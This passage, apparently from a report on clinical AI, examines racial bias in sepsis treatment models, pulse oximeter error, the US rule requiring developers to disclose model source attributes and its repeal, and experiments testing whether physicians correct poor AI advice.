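Hospitals also seem to record care differently. In the study's data, 1% of Boston patients and 57% of Pittsburgh patients were on a ventilator when septic shock began, although their median organ-failure scores were similar (4 and 5). Illness can hardly explain a gap that large. More likely, the two datasets defined "on a ventilator" differently, or one was missing many entries. A model that relies on this variable could give different advice for identical patients because their hospitals keep records differently.

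The gap is probably even wider for hospitals in poorer countries, which are missing from these datasets and may have fewer ventilators, laboratory tests and drugs.

### Race in the vital signs

Deleting race from the data does not stop a model from treating racial groups differently. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) trained models to tell 844 Black eICU patients from 844 white ones of similar age, sex, diagnosis and severity. The models received only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. Given one Black and one white patient at random, the best model would correctly identify the Black patient 74% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

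The oximeter readings were the most informative measurement. A model that used them with heart and breathing rates scored 72%, but only 60% when the team replaced them with arterial saturation. How often staff took the measurements was of little use (57%). The team excluded Asian American and Native American patients because it had only 177 and 84 of them, respectively, an example of how small groups are left out of research.

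These results do not show that any treatment model uses race in this way. A model that did could harm certain patients by learning that they usually receive less oxygen and recommending the same, or help them by learning that their readings are too high and correcting for it. Paulus and Kent argue that when doctor and patient both want the most accurate estimate, including race can improve decisions for every group if it adds information the other variables lack. For oxygen treatment, measured skin tone would provide that information better than race.

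### What a clinician can correct

A clinician reviewing a model's recommendation usually relies on the same oximeter reading that the model used. If the monitor shows 94% when the true saturation is 90%, the clinician will agree with the model, but that agreement is not evidence that the recommendation is right. In HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026), the critical-care specialist Thomas Valley says that a falsely normal reading might, for example, lead an emergency doctor not to admit a patient, or an intensive-care doctor to withhold steroids from a patient with COVID-19.

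A clinician who doubts a pulse oximeter reading can order a blood gas, which is practical in intensive care because many patients already have a tube in an artery. The 903 patients in the English study had about six blood gases each in 24 hours. The difficulty is knowing when to distrust a normal reading. In the data of Wong and colleagues, the risk of hidden hypoxemia reached 5% at a reading of 94% in white patients, 95% in Asian patients, and 97% in Black and Hispanic patients. A doctor who orders the test only at readings of 94% or below would miss many of the patients who most need it.

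A blood gas result also goes out of date. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans' hospitals, looked at patients whose oximeter had recently agreed with a blood gas. This agreement gave some assurance that later normal readings were safe to trust for white patients, but less for Black patients, whose readings were less consistent.

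Software would not need a human reviewer to use arterial saturation whenever it is available, or to request a new blood gas when its advice depends on an old one. It could apply the same rules to every patient, whereas staff in the records ordered a first blood gas half as often for Black patients as for white patients.

Clinicians can do less about the other sources of bias. A doctor may know that a model's training data included few patients like the one being treated, which is a good reason to give the model's estimate less weight. But the doctor still won't know whether the estimate is too high or too low. The doctor's own experience may come from the same hospitals, with the same gaps and treatment habits.

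### A model less biased than standard scores

One advantage of software over clinicians here is that developers can measure its bias and retrain it. Allen, Mataraso and colleagues did this in *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* (2020) with a model that predicts death in hospital, using 28,460 MIMIC-III patients. They weighted each patient by the number of patients of the same race and outcome expected if race and death were unrelated, divided by the number observed. By their figures, 1,322 nonwhite patients died, compared with about 1,678 expected, so each of those who died would count as 1.27 patients in training if the team had not also divided patients by age.

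The team then compared how often each method failed to flag patients who later died. The difference between white and nonwhite patients was 1.6 percentage points for the model (p = 0.20). It was 3.8 points for SAPS II and 7.4 points for MEWS, two standard scores that doctors use to judge severity, and both differences were statistically significant. The model was also more accurate overall than either score. A hospital that already uses one of these scores would keep the more biased tool if it rejected the model because algorithms can be biased.

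The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The company that developed the model ran the study, and a third standard score, APACHE, did about as well on bias, with a difference of 1.9 points. The model's difference was 2.3 points before reweighting, so the reweighting changed little. The study also put all nonwhite patients in a single category.

Equal rates of missed deaths are also only one definition of fairness. Paulus and Kent give an example of a test that, in each of two groups, detects 80% of bad outcomes and correctly clears 80% of the other patients. If 20% of one group and 30% of the other have a bad outcome, a positive result means a 50% risk in the first group and a 63% risk in the second. When the groups' overall risks differ, no imperfect test can have the same error rates in both groups and also have each result indicate the same risk.

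Both definitions concern forecasts. Evaluating treatment recommendations requires checking that the estimated treatment effect is right in each group, which again takes many patients.

### Using a model only where it works

In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) compare three policies for a model that helps most patients but may not work for an under-represented group: delay the model until it works for everyone, release it for everyone now, or release it only for groups in which it works. They defend the third policy when using the model would harm the excluded group.

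Their clearest case is a breast-cancer model from the University of Cambridge, trained on almost a million women and offered only to women. Men's cancers differ and data on them are scarce, so the model could mislead men. Withholding it from women would not help any man. Their harder case is an app that identifies skin conditions. Its underlying model was trained on 16,530 samples, 46 of which came from people with the darkest skin type.

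The objection to offering a tool only to light-skinned patients is that it would compound historic injustice, since data on dark skin may be scarce partly because of racism and the distrust it created. Vandersluis and Savulescu take this seriously but argue that delaying the app would lead to deaths without making it any more accurate for dark skin. They want developers to tell patients about the gap, provide the excluded group with extra services and urgently collect the missing data. If a less accurate tool would still do the group more good than harm, they favor offering it to everyone, with its accuracy stated for each group.

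In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 patients belong to well-represented groups, and a model saves 18 lives among them. Among the other 100, it either causes three additional deaths or saves one life.

| Net lives saved | If it harms the 100 | If it helps the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Release for everyone | 15 | 19 |
| Release only for the 900 | 18 | 18 |

Delay is the worst choice in both columns. The choice between the other two depends on whether the model helps or harms the smaller group, and a 12-point margin of error is far too wide to tell. Excluding Black patients might therefore protect them from a bad rule or deny them a good one. In the breast-cancer case, there was a biological reason to expect poor results in men. For vasopressin, evidence on Black patients is scarce, but there is no comparable reason to expect them to respond differently.

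To guard against errors that come from the oximeter, hospitals could use an oxygen model only when a recent blood gas confirms the reading. This would be better than sorting patients by race, because it would protect anyone whose oximeter is wrong for any reason and would not exclude patients with dark skin whose readings are accurate.

When the data include too few patients from a group, a randomized trial could give some members of that group access to the model and also produce the missing data. One hospital could not enroll enough patients alone. MIMIC-IV includes 262 Black patients with septic shock from 12 years of records, or about 22 a year. At that rate, the Boston hospital would need about 85 years to enroll the 1,858 patients required for a margin of 4.5 points.

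## Disclosing a model's limits: the US source-attribute rule and research statements

To judge whether a model is safe for its Black patients, a hospital needs to know how many Black patients the training data included and how the developer tested the results. Since January 2025, a US rule has required makers of certified health record software to make such information available for the predictive tools they supply. The requirement ends on December 28, 2026, because the agency that wrote it concluded that few clinicians used the information.

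### What developers have to state

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification program for electronic health record software. Developers don't have to take part, but hospitals need certified software for a Medicare program that affects their payments, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

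ONC (2024) introduced the requirement in its HTI-1 rule. It applies to tools that learn relationships from training data and produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes this definition, which covers tools that recommend a vasopressor dose as well as those that issue sepsis alerts. The developer must provide 31 "source attributes" for each tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) and Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) list the main subjects these attributes cover.

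| Subject | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| Origin | Who built the tool and who paid for it |
| Use | Its output, its intended purpose and patients, uses to avoid, and known risks |
| Training data | Which patients the data included, and whether the tool uses race, sex, age or social circumstances |
| Fairness | What the developer did to prevent unfair results |
| Validation | How the developer tested the tool and how well it performed |
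| Upkeep | How the developer monitors and updates it |

The rule sets no minimum for any of these. A developer can report that nobody has tested the tool on outside data and still comply. A card for the vasopressin model would show how few of its training patients were Black, but the rule would not stop a hospital from using the model for Black patients.

Developers must write the source attributes in plain language and can show them directly or behind a click or link. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), only a limited set of users can switch a tool on, so a hospital committee can read the attributes first. Doctors can also read them during care. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC encouraged doctors to ask hospital leaders and developers to "show me the source attributes!"

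The card describes the tool in general, so a doctor has to work out whether a given warning applies to a particular patient. Developers do not have to show the card to patients. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the duty covers tools supplied as part of certified software. It does not cover a model that a hospital builds itself or takes from a research group.

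### Why ONC is ending the requirement

ONC proposed the change on December 29, 2025, as part of a larger deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The proposal received more than 6,400 public comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. In response, ONC decided to remove 14 certification criteria instead of 34, but it kept its proposed changes to AI disclosure. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on October 28. It removes the source attributes, users' access to them, and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

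From December 28, certification will require less disclosure about decision-support tools than it did in 2023, before HTI-1. Certified software then had to show each tool's developer, funding source, publication reference and release date. HTI-1 included those four items in its own list, and the older criterion expired in January 2025. HTI-5 removes the whole list, and National Law Review reports that ONC declined to bring the older criterion back.

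ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and for nondiscrimination law. The proposal had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the agency expects the rule to save $108.1 million a year, or $1.55 billion in present value. Those figures are for the whole rule, so the cost of the cards can't be determined from them.

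The claim about clinicians is plausible, since a doctor adjusting a vasopressor at night has no time to read 31 attributes. But it came from developers, who pay for the cards. ONC also proposed removing the requirement less than a year after it took effect, which left little time to show that the cards were clinically useful.

Nonalgorithmic reports the main reply from the public comments, which is that the cards are really for the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety. If a committee reads a card once and rejects the tool, its decision affects thousands of patients, but the usage log records only one view, so counting how often clinicians open the cards does not measure this benefit.

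The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that removing it would shift the work of vetting AI to them, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). In its general response to complaints about shifted costs, ONC said that customers probably already pay for the removed functions and that separate charges would make prices clearer. This response does not address how hospitals will get information about the AI. A developer can write one card for all its customers, but each hospital must now ask for the facts in its own contract, and a small rural hospital may have little power to insist.

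Developers may keep their cards voluntarily, because HTI-5 does not require them to remove anything, but they will not have to update the cards. If a developer retrains a model and leaves the old card in place, a hospital could rely on test results from a version it no longer uses. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which could be proposed before the end of 2026.

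### The duty not to discriminate

Hospitals remain responsible for unfair results even if developers tell them less. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health-insurance law, bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under it applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Both duties took effect in May 2025. In October 2026, ONC cited the nondiscrimination rule as a reason the cards were unnecessary.

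Yet the cards are one way for hospitals to meet that duty. The source attributes include whether a tool uses demographic data, and ONC told clinicians in 2024 that the attributes could help them comply with the nondiscrimination requirements. After December 28, hospitals will still need to know whether a tool uses race, but certification will no longer require developers to tell them.

The duty to look for tools that use race also does not cover tools that treat racial groups differently without using race as an input, as a dosing tool that relies on pulse oximeters might. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but the hospital would have to compare the tool's results between groups to discover the problem.

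### What research papers disclose

Research teams built most of the treatment models discussed so far, and no company supplies them in certified software, so disclosure of their limits depends on scientific custom. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed a common format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a short document that gives a model's intended use and its measured performance in different groups of people.

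Two sets of guidance adapt this idea to medicine. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) published TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for papers about clinical prediction models. Its items include reporting performance in important subgroups and describing what the researchers did about fairness. The STANDING Together recommendations, by Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), also cover the datasets themselves. Under these recommendations, dataset publishers should state which groups the data leaves out, how it records traits such as ethnicity, and what biases they know of. Dataset users should test their models in the groups most at risk of harm.

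A paper can follow reporting guidance and still give clinicians little information about who might be harmed. Tan and colleagues reported their 2026 sepsis study under TRIPOD+AI, although that checklist is for models that predict outcomes and theirs recommends treatment. A language model scored each discharge summary from 1 to 5 on how well the patient's stay had gone, and the team derived the reward from those scores. They warn in their limitations section that the reward "may inherit biases present in either documentation practices or model inference", but they do not name any group of patients who might be affected or estimate the size of the error.

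Three clinicians rated 150 of the summaries to check the language model's scores. The model's scores agreed with theirs almost as well as theirs agreed with one another (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement), which is good evidence that the model scores summaries much as clinicians do. But this check cannot detect bias in the summaries themselves. If doctors wrote less about the recovery of patients who needed an interpreter, both the clinicians and the model would score those patients too low. The team could measure that error by comparing the scores with later survival or independence at home, separately for patients with and without an interpreter.

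Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that requiring a discharge summary may have favored well-documented patients. Data processing then removed another 5,224 of 30,594 hospital stays, or 17%. Before using the policy, a reader would need to know whether the removed patients were older, sicker or more often from a minority group than those who remained.

Sometimes a study's results contain the useful warning about a model's limits. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used 47,144 MIMIC-IV stays to train two policies for giving painkillers and sedatives. One policy minimized only reported pain, and the other also counted deaths up to 30 days after discharge. They list general limitations, including confounding, selection bias and past practice that may have been poor, and leave the study of vulnerable subgroups to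 later work.

Their comparison of the policies is much more specific. As patients' burden of other illnesses rose, the pain-only policy shifted toward higher opioid doses and less propofol, a sedative, while the other policy did the opposite. Closer agreement between doctors and the pain-only policy was associated with slightly higher mortality (correlation 0.119), and closer agreement with the other policy was associated with lower mortality (−0.316). Confounding could explain part of both correlations. Even so, a clinician can learn from the comparison which patients to worry about and in which direction the dose may be wrong. This is especially important because the clinician knows the patients' diagnoses, which neither policy had access to.

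### A warning that a clinician can use

"The training data may be biased" is true of every model trained on hospital records, so it gives no reason to prefer one model to another or to trust a model less for one patient than for another. A usable warning specifies the affected group, the number of its members in the data, the size and direction of the error, and what the user should do.

The right treatment can depend on the size and direction of a tool's bias. Suppose a tool estimates that a drug lowers a patient's risk of death by 4 percentage points. If the tool overstates the benefit by 1 point for similar patients, the drug still lowers the risk by 3 points. If it overstates the benefit by 6 points, the drug raises the risk by 2 points. A doctor who has read only that the data may be biased cannot know which case applies.

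Often the developer does not know the direction either, because the group is too small. The warning should then give the number of patients and the margin of error. A statement for an imaginary sepsis tool, with invented figures, might read:

> This tool estimates how starting a vasopressor now, instead of waiting an hour, would change an adult's risk of dying in hospital. It is intended only for sepsis in intensive care, and not for use in pregnancy, because the training data included no pregnant patients. The developer trained the tool on 12,000 patients at four US hospitals, including 9,000 white and 600 Black patients. The margin of error for the average effect is 2 percentage points in white patients and 7 in Black patients. The developer does not know whether following the tool helps or harms Black patients. For them, this estimate alone does not justify departing from usual care. When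 a pulse oximeter reads at least 3 points too high, the tool understates the benefit of treatment by 4 points on average. In testing, this happened in 9% of patients with dark skin and 3% of those with light skin. If the tool advises waiting and the last arterial blood gas is more than four hours old, the clinician needs a new one before deciding.

The margins come from the same formula as those for the vasopressin data, with 30% mortality. A purchasing committee would want much more, including the funding source and the full test results. A doctor at the bedside mainly needs the last instruction, which software could show only when the tool advises waiting and the blood gas result is old.

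The instruction about Black patients is harder to defend because it raises the same dilemma as releasing a model only for some groups. Stating the numbers does not resolve the dilemma, but it lets hospitals see that they are making this choice and decide whether to collect more data.

### Whether explanations and wording change decisions

A true and specific warning is useful only if people act on it. The best-known experiments tested related measures, such as explanations of a model's output and the wording of its advice.

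In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. Each clinician saw some written cases without AI, some with a standard model's predictions and some with those of a deliberately biased model. One bias was to rate pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or older. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations, which were heat maps showing the parts of the chest X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model. For the biased model, the heat maps highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis.

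| Diagnostic accuracy | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, much more than the standard model raised it, and explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points (95% CI −2.7 to 7.2). On these figures, clinicians who weren't shown explanations would be more accurate ignoring the AI if it were biased for more than about a fifth of their patients.

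The heat maps could have helped clinicians notice that the model overdiagnosed pneumonia in old people, but most clinicians did not benefit from them. This is a strong reason not to count on explanations to expose bias, though it is weaker evidence about disclosure, because nobody told these clinicians about the fault in plain words.

The wording of a model's output seems to matter more. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people descriptions of mental-health emergencies and asked whether to send medical help or the police. Without AI, their decisions did not depend on the race or religion of the person in crisis. When a biased system recommended calling the police, both groups chose the police more often for African American and Muslim men. When the same system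 flagged a risk of violence without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased.

This favors software that gives an estimate without recommending a treatment. But the flags may have been harmless because people largely disregarded them, in which case correct flags would also do little good. The participants were also responding to written scenarios about police calls, which is very different from choosing a drug dose in intensive care.

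*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, including several of the AI Clinician's developers, reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed two drugs for patients described on a computer. Suggested doses from an AI clearly influenced the prescriptions. Adding a simple explanation, which showed how important each patient characteristic had been, did not increase that influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations also did not match the effect on their prescriptions. Asking clinicians whether they like a model card would therefore be a poor way to learn whether it improves care.

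None of the three experiments tested a statement like the one for the imaginary sepsis tool. A direct test would give doctors the same biased advice with no warning, a general warning or a specific one. It would include patients for whom the advice is right, and count both the errors doctors correct and the errors they introduce by overriding the advice. In the earlier example, where the software is wrong for 10 patients in 100, 20 overrides at random correct 2 errors and introduce 18. A general warning could have that effect. If a specific warning instead led doctors to reject the advice for 8 of the 10 affected patients and 2 of the other 90, it would correct 8 errors and introduce 2.

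### Checking after the software goes live

A card describes a model at the time of testing. Patients, treatments and equipment change afterwards, so someone has to keep comparing the tool's advice with patients' outcomes. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool once it was in use.

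The summary's title goes beyond that finding. A study may not mention an oversight committee that exists. Even if the studies were a random sample of deployments, zero out of 12 would be compatible with up to about 22% of deployments having such a mechanism. Yesil does not name the review, so readers cannot check how the studies were chosen or what counted as formal. The review still supports the modest conclusion that published accounts of clinical AI cover oversight before launch far more than oversight after it.

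Continued checking can reveal how often human review changes a model's result, which a description of the training data cannot. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, AI vendors help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. Records released after a lawsuit show that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that human clinical review raised the figure to 84%. Out of every 100 requests, reviewers therefore approved 22 of the 38 that the AI had not. The AI was not necessarily wrong in those 22 cases, because a system might be set up to approve only clear cases and pass the rest to people.

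Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, monitor the tools themselves and record every override. For treatment tools, each override record needs to include the patient's outcome, since a disagreement alone does not show whether the clinician or the tool was right.

Local monitoring, however diligent, is also limited by the number of patients a hospital treats. In five years, the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data would treat only about 110 Black patients with septic shock, so the margin of error for a treatment's effect on their mortality would be at least 18 percentage points. Data from 50 such hospitals would narrow the margin to less than 3 points. A developer that supplies the same tool to all 50 is well placed to pool those records, but from December 28 the certification rules will no longer require it to manage the tool's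 risks.

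## An experiment with 228 physicians: do clinicians correct poor advice?

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested whether clinicians correct poor advice. They gave 228 US critical-care physicians advice from a model that was often wrong about the experiment's patients. The physicians chose much better treatments than the model did, but it is unclear whether the advice led them to better choices than they would have made alone.

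### How the model picks a treatment

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) had introduced the model in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. They took MIMIC-IV records of patients with suspected sepsis, altered or hid some of the values, and trained a neural network to restore the originals. To do this well, the network must learn which values tend to occur together, and it comes to give similar numerical descriptions to patients in similar condition. For a new patient, the model uses these descriptions to find the 100 most similar moments in past patients' stays.

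The model then sorts the 100 cases by what doctors did over the next four hours. Four options for fluid (none, up to a liter, more than a liter, or a diuretic, which removes fluid through the kidneys) and three for vasopressors (none, one or several) make twelve possible treatments. The model calculates the share of patients in each group who died in hospital and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. Unlike the AI Clinician, it does not plan a sequence of treatments.

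This is easy to explain to a doctor, but the groups can be very small. Suppose that 20% of patients would die under any treatment, and that 10 of the 100 similar patients received an unusual one. There is a 38% chance that at most one of those 10 died, which would make the unusual treatment seem to cut mortality by at least half.

Confounding is also a problem. On the sample screen published with the experiment, the model recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors, which doctors tend to do when patients are already recovering.

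### Better than doctors overall, but not in complex cases

Sivaraman and colleagues first compared the model with the original doctors' decisions for 6,928 other MIMIC-IV patients, using weighted importance sampling. The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death, with small adjustments for changes in organ failure. They then repeated the comparison for four kinds of complex patient.

| Patients | Number | Model's score minus doctors' (95% CI) | Change in that difference, compared with other patients (95% CI) |
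|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | 2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) | |
| Many abnormal results | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 (−9.73 to −1.42) |
| Widely differing options | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 (−8.11 to −1.29) |
| Many options | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 (−8.56 to 0.82) |
| Severe organ failure | 1,819 | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 (−4.26 to 3.19) |

Survival scores 30 points higher than death, so an overall gain of 2.97 would mean roughly 10 fewer deaths per 100 patients. That is a lot for a model that agreed with the doctors on fluids 67.6% of the time and on vasopressors 90.5% of the time, and, as with the AI Clinician, the size of the gain is a reason to doubt the estimate.

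The model's advantage disappeared in patients with many abnormal results or widely differing treatment options. The intervals for these groups include zero, so the model may be somewhat better or worse than doctors for them. The advantage may have disappeared partly because each treatment's mortality figure is based on fewer patients when doctors treated similar patients in many different ways. Severe organ failure by itself made little difference.

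### Six difficult patients

The team wrote up six complex cases from the Boston records. One was an 87-year-old woman with pneumonia and a newly irregular heartbeat, whose mean arterial pressure had fallen to 58 mm Hg. More fluid might raise it but could make her lungs worse, and she was already breathing 100% oxygen through a mask. A vasopressor could disturb her heart rhythm further.

Physicians chose from a list of 14 to 16 treatments for the next four hours. The list contained the model's twelve treatments and a few conditional plans, which the model cannot propose, such as giving fluid and adding a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond. Five intensive-care doctors with 15 to 22 years of experience had already rated every treatment from 1 (most likely harmful) to 7 (most likely helpful) without seeing the model's output. The treatments with the highest rating for a patient counted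 as optimal, and each case had one to four of them.

The team randomly assigned each physician to one form of advice. Some saw the single treatment with the lowest estimated mortality. Others saw two or three options to consider, and the rest saw one to three options to avoid because their estimated mortality was highest. The team expected the less directive forms to leave more room for physicians' own judgment. Each physician treated at least four patients, including one without advice for comparison.

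| Advice | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the advice | Odds ratio compared with no advice (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58) |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63) |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.22) |

No form of advice was significantly better than none. The interval for the single recommendation excludes 1, but the p-value was 0.077 after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The single recommendation did lead to significantly better choices than advice on which options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% CI 1.39 to 3.12).

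The preregistered analysis, which used the whole seven-point scale, found weaker results. The single recommendation had an odds ratio of 1.22 (0.89 to 1.67) compared with no advice, and its advantage over the options to avoid was barely significant (p = 0.049). One secondary analysis found a significant benefit over no advice, but it adjusted for the quality of the advice and counted treatments rated nearly as high as the best.

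Physicians who saw the model's recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the model, but this gap is weak evidence that physicians correct bad advice. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, so they would have beaten the model by about 15 points if they had ignored it completely. Only the other 9 points could be a benefit of seeing the recommendation, and that difference could be due to chance.

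### Correction or compromise

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice. The increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor, so the experiment gives no clear sign that physicians recognized and rejected poor recommendations.

Many physicians chose a neighboring treatment, one step away from the recommendation in either fluid or vasopressors. The share of neighboring choices rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor (p = 0.09) and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good (p = 0.003). Under poor advice, neighboring treatments were also far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. For a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, for example, the share of physicians who made a vasopressor conditional on her response to fluid was 24 points higher with the recommendation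 than without advice.

Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and think that a surprising recommendation makes physicians reassess the patient. Physicians in this group were more likely to report that the advice had made them second-guess their plan. One wrote that the advice "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

Physicians could produce much the same pattern without judging the quality of the advice, if each moved one step from their own plan toward whatever the software recommended. Almost half of the physicians without advice chose a treatment one step from the good recommendation. One step would take them to the recommended treatment, so the share of neighboring choices would fall. Most were further from the poor recommendation, so one step would bring some of them to a neighboring treatment, and the share would rise.

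These explanations predict different results when the advice is worse. If physicians reassess the patient, they should also choose well when the recommendation is far off. If they only compromise, they do well when the best treatment lies between their own plan and the software's. A physician who rightly plans one vasopressor and no fluid would do worse by moving toward a recommendation of two liters of fluid and no vasopressor. The experiment had only six cases, too few to tell the two explanations apart.

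The other forms of advice led physicians to make clearer errors. When the software listed poor treatments to consider, physicians chose one of them in 17.8% of decisions, compared with 1.8% without advice. When it warned against good treatments, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Of the 158 physicians who wrote comments, 23 said that being told what not to do was less helpful than being told what to do, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

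### Earlier experiments on sepsis advice

Earlier experiments had found signs of both reasoned compromise and a general pull toward the advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients on a screen. For three patients, the clinicians saw recommendations from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. The team chose moments when the software's recommendation differed from what most doctors had done.

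Seven clinicians ignored the software every time, and two always accepted at least part of its advice. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The largest group, twelve clinicians, negotiated. They might accept the fluid but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or delay one of the treatments. One planned to give fluids first and add the recommended vasopressor if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. This was a reasoned change to the advice because it would use information that was not yet available.

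Eleven of the 24 clinicians wanted bedside information that the software lacked, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to having their legs raised, which shows whether more fluid is likely to help. Explanations of the recommendations made clinicians more confident in the software but did not make them agree with it more often. They chose the software's treatment about 42% of the time when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they did not.

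The advice may still have affected choices that did not match it. Clinicians agreed with most senior doctors in 63% of decisions without advice and 50% with it, although this difference could be due to chance. With advice, clinicians departed from the senior doctors' choice in 36 decisions, and only six of those decisions fully matched the software's advice.

Nagendran and colleagues found that simple explanations did not add to the software's influence. They also measured that influence in exact doses, sometimes showing doctors the AI Clinician's dose and sometimes what other doctors had given similar patients. The software's suggestion shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour. The other doctors' doses shifted them by an average of 70 mL an hour, which was not statistically significant. Doctors' experience and attitudes to AI had little connection with how closely they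 followed the software.

Prescriptions became more varied when the suggested dose was higher than doctors usually chose, and less varied when it was lower.

Neither study could show whether the changes were improvements, because neither had a standard for the right treatment. The 2026 experiment added the expert panel to provide one. The experiment focused on complex patients because the intensive-care teams that Sivaraman and colleagues observed for *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* wanted help most with those patients.

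### Experts' ratings as the standard

"Poor advice" in the 2026 experiment means advice that five experts rated below the best option. Their ratings differed by more than three points on the seven-point scale for 28 of the 88 treatments, and they settled those ratings by discussion. If the model had found a treatment that works better than experts believe, the experts' ratings would have classed it as an error. This matters for models such as OVISS, which may be useful because they disagree with current practice. Physicians who moved unconventional advice closer to current practice would score well with the panel whether or not their patients lived longer.

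The cases were also written descriptions, so physicians could not examine patients or wait to see how they responded. They spent a median of 106 seconds on each decision. At the bedside they would know more than the model, which might help them correct it, but they would also have to deal with interruptions and other patients.

The participants volunteered from lists of 1,691 physicians. About 87% worked in academic settings, and 78% rated themselves experts in treating sepsis. Less experienced doctors might accept more bad advice or benefit more from good advice.

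The most important limit is that the team selected complex cases, where the model had lost its advantage over doctors. The results support having a physician review advice for such patients, but they do not show that review helps in ordinary cases. If the model is better than doctors in ordinary cases, physicians' habit of following its recommendations only partway would make treatment worse. A hospital could use the study's measures of complexity to flag the patients who most need a physician's judgment, although the evidence that the model does better for the others comes only from off-policy evaluation.

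### Learning from overrides

Physicians are better at rejecting advice that is plainly dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians treated a mannequin in a simulated intensive-care room. The researchers wrote the software's recommendations themselves and made a third of them unsafe, with extreme doses. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases when they asked for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones.

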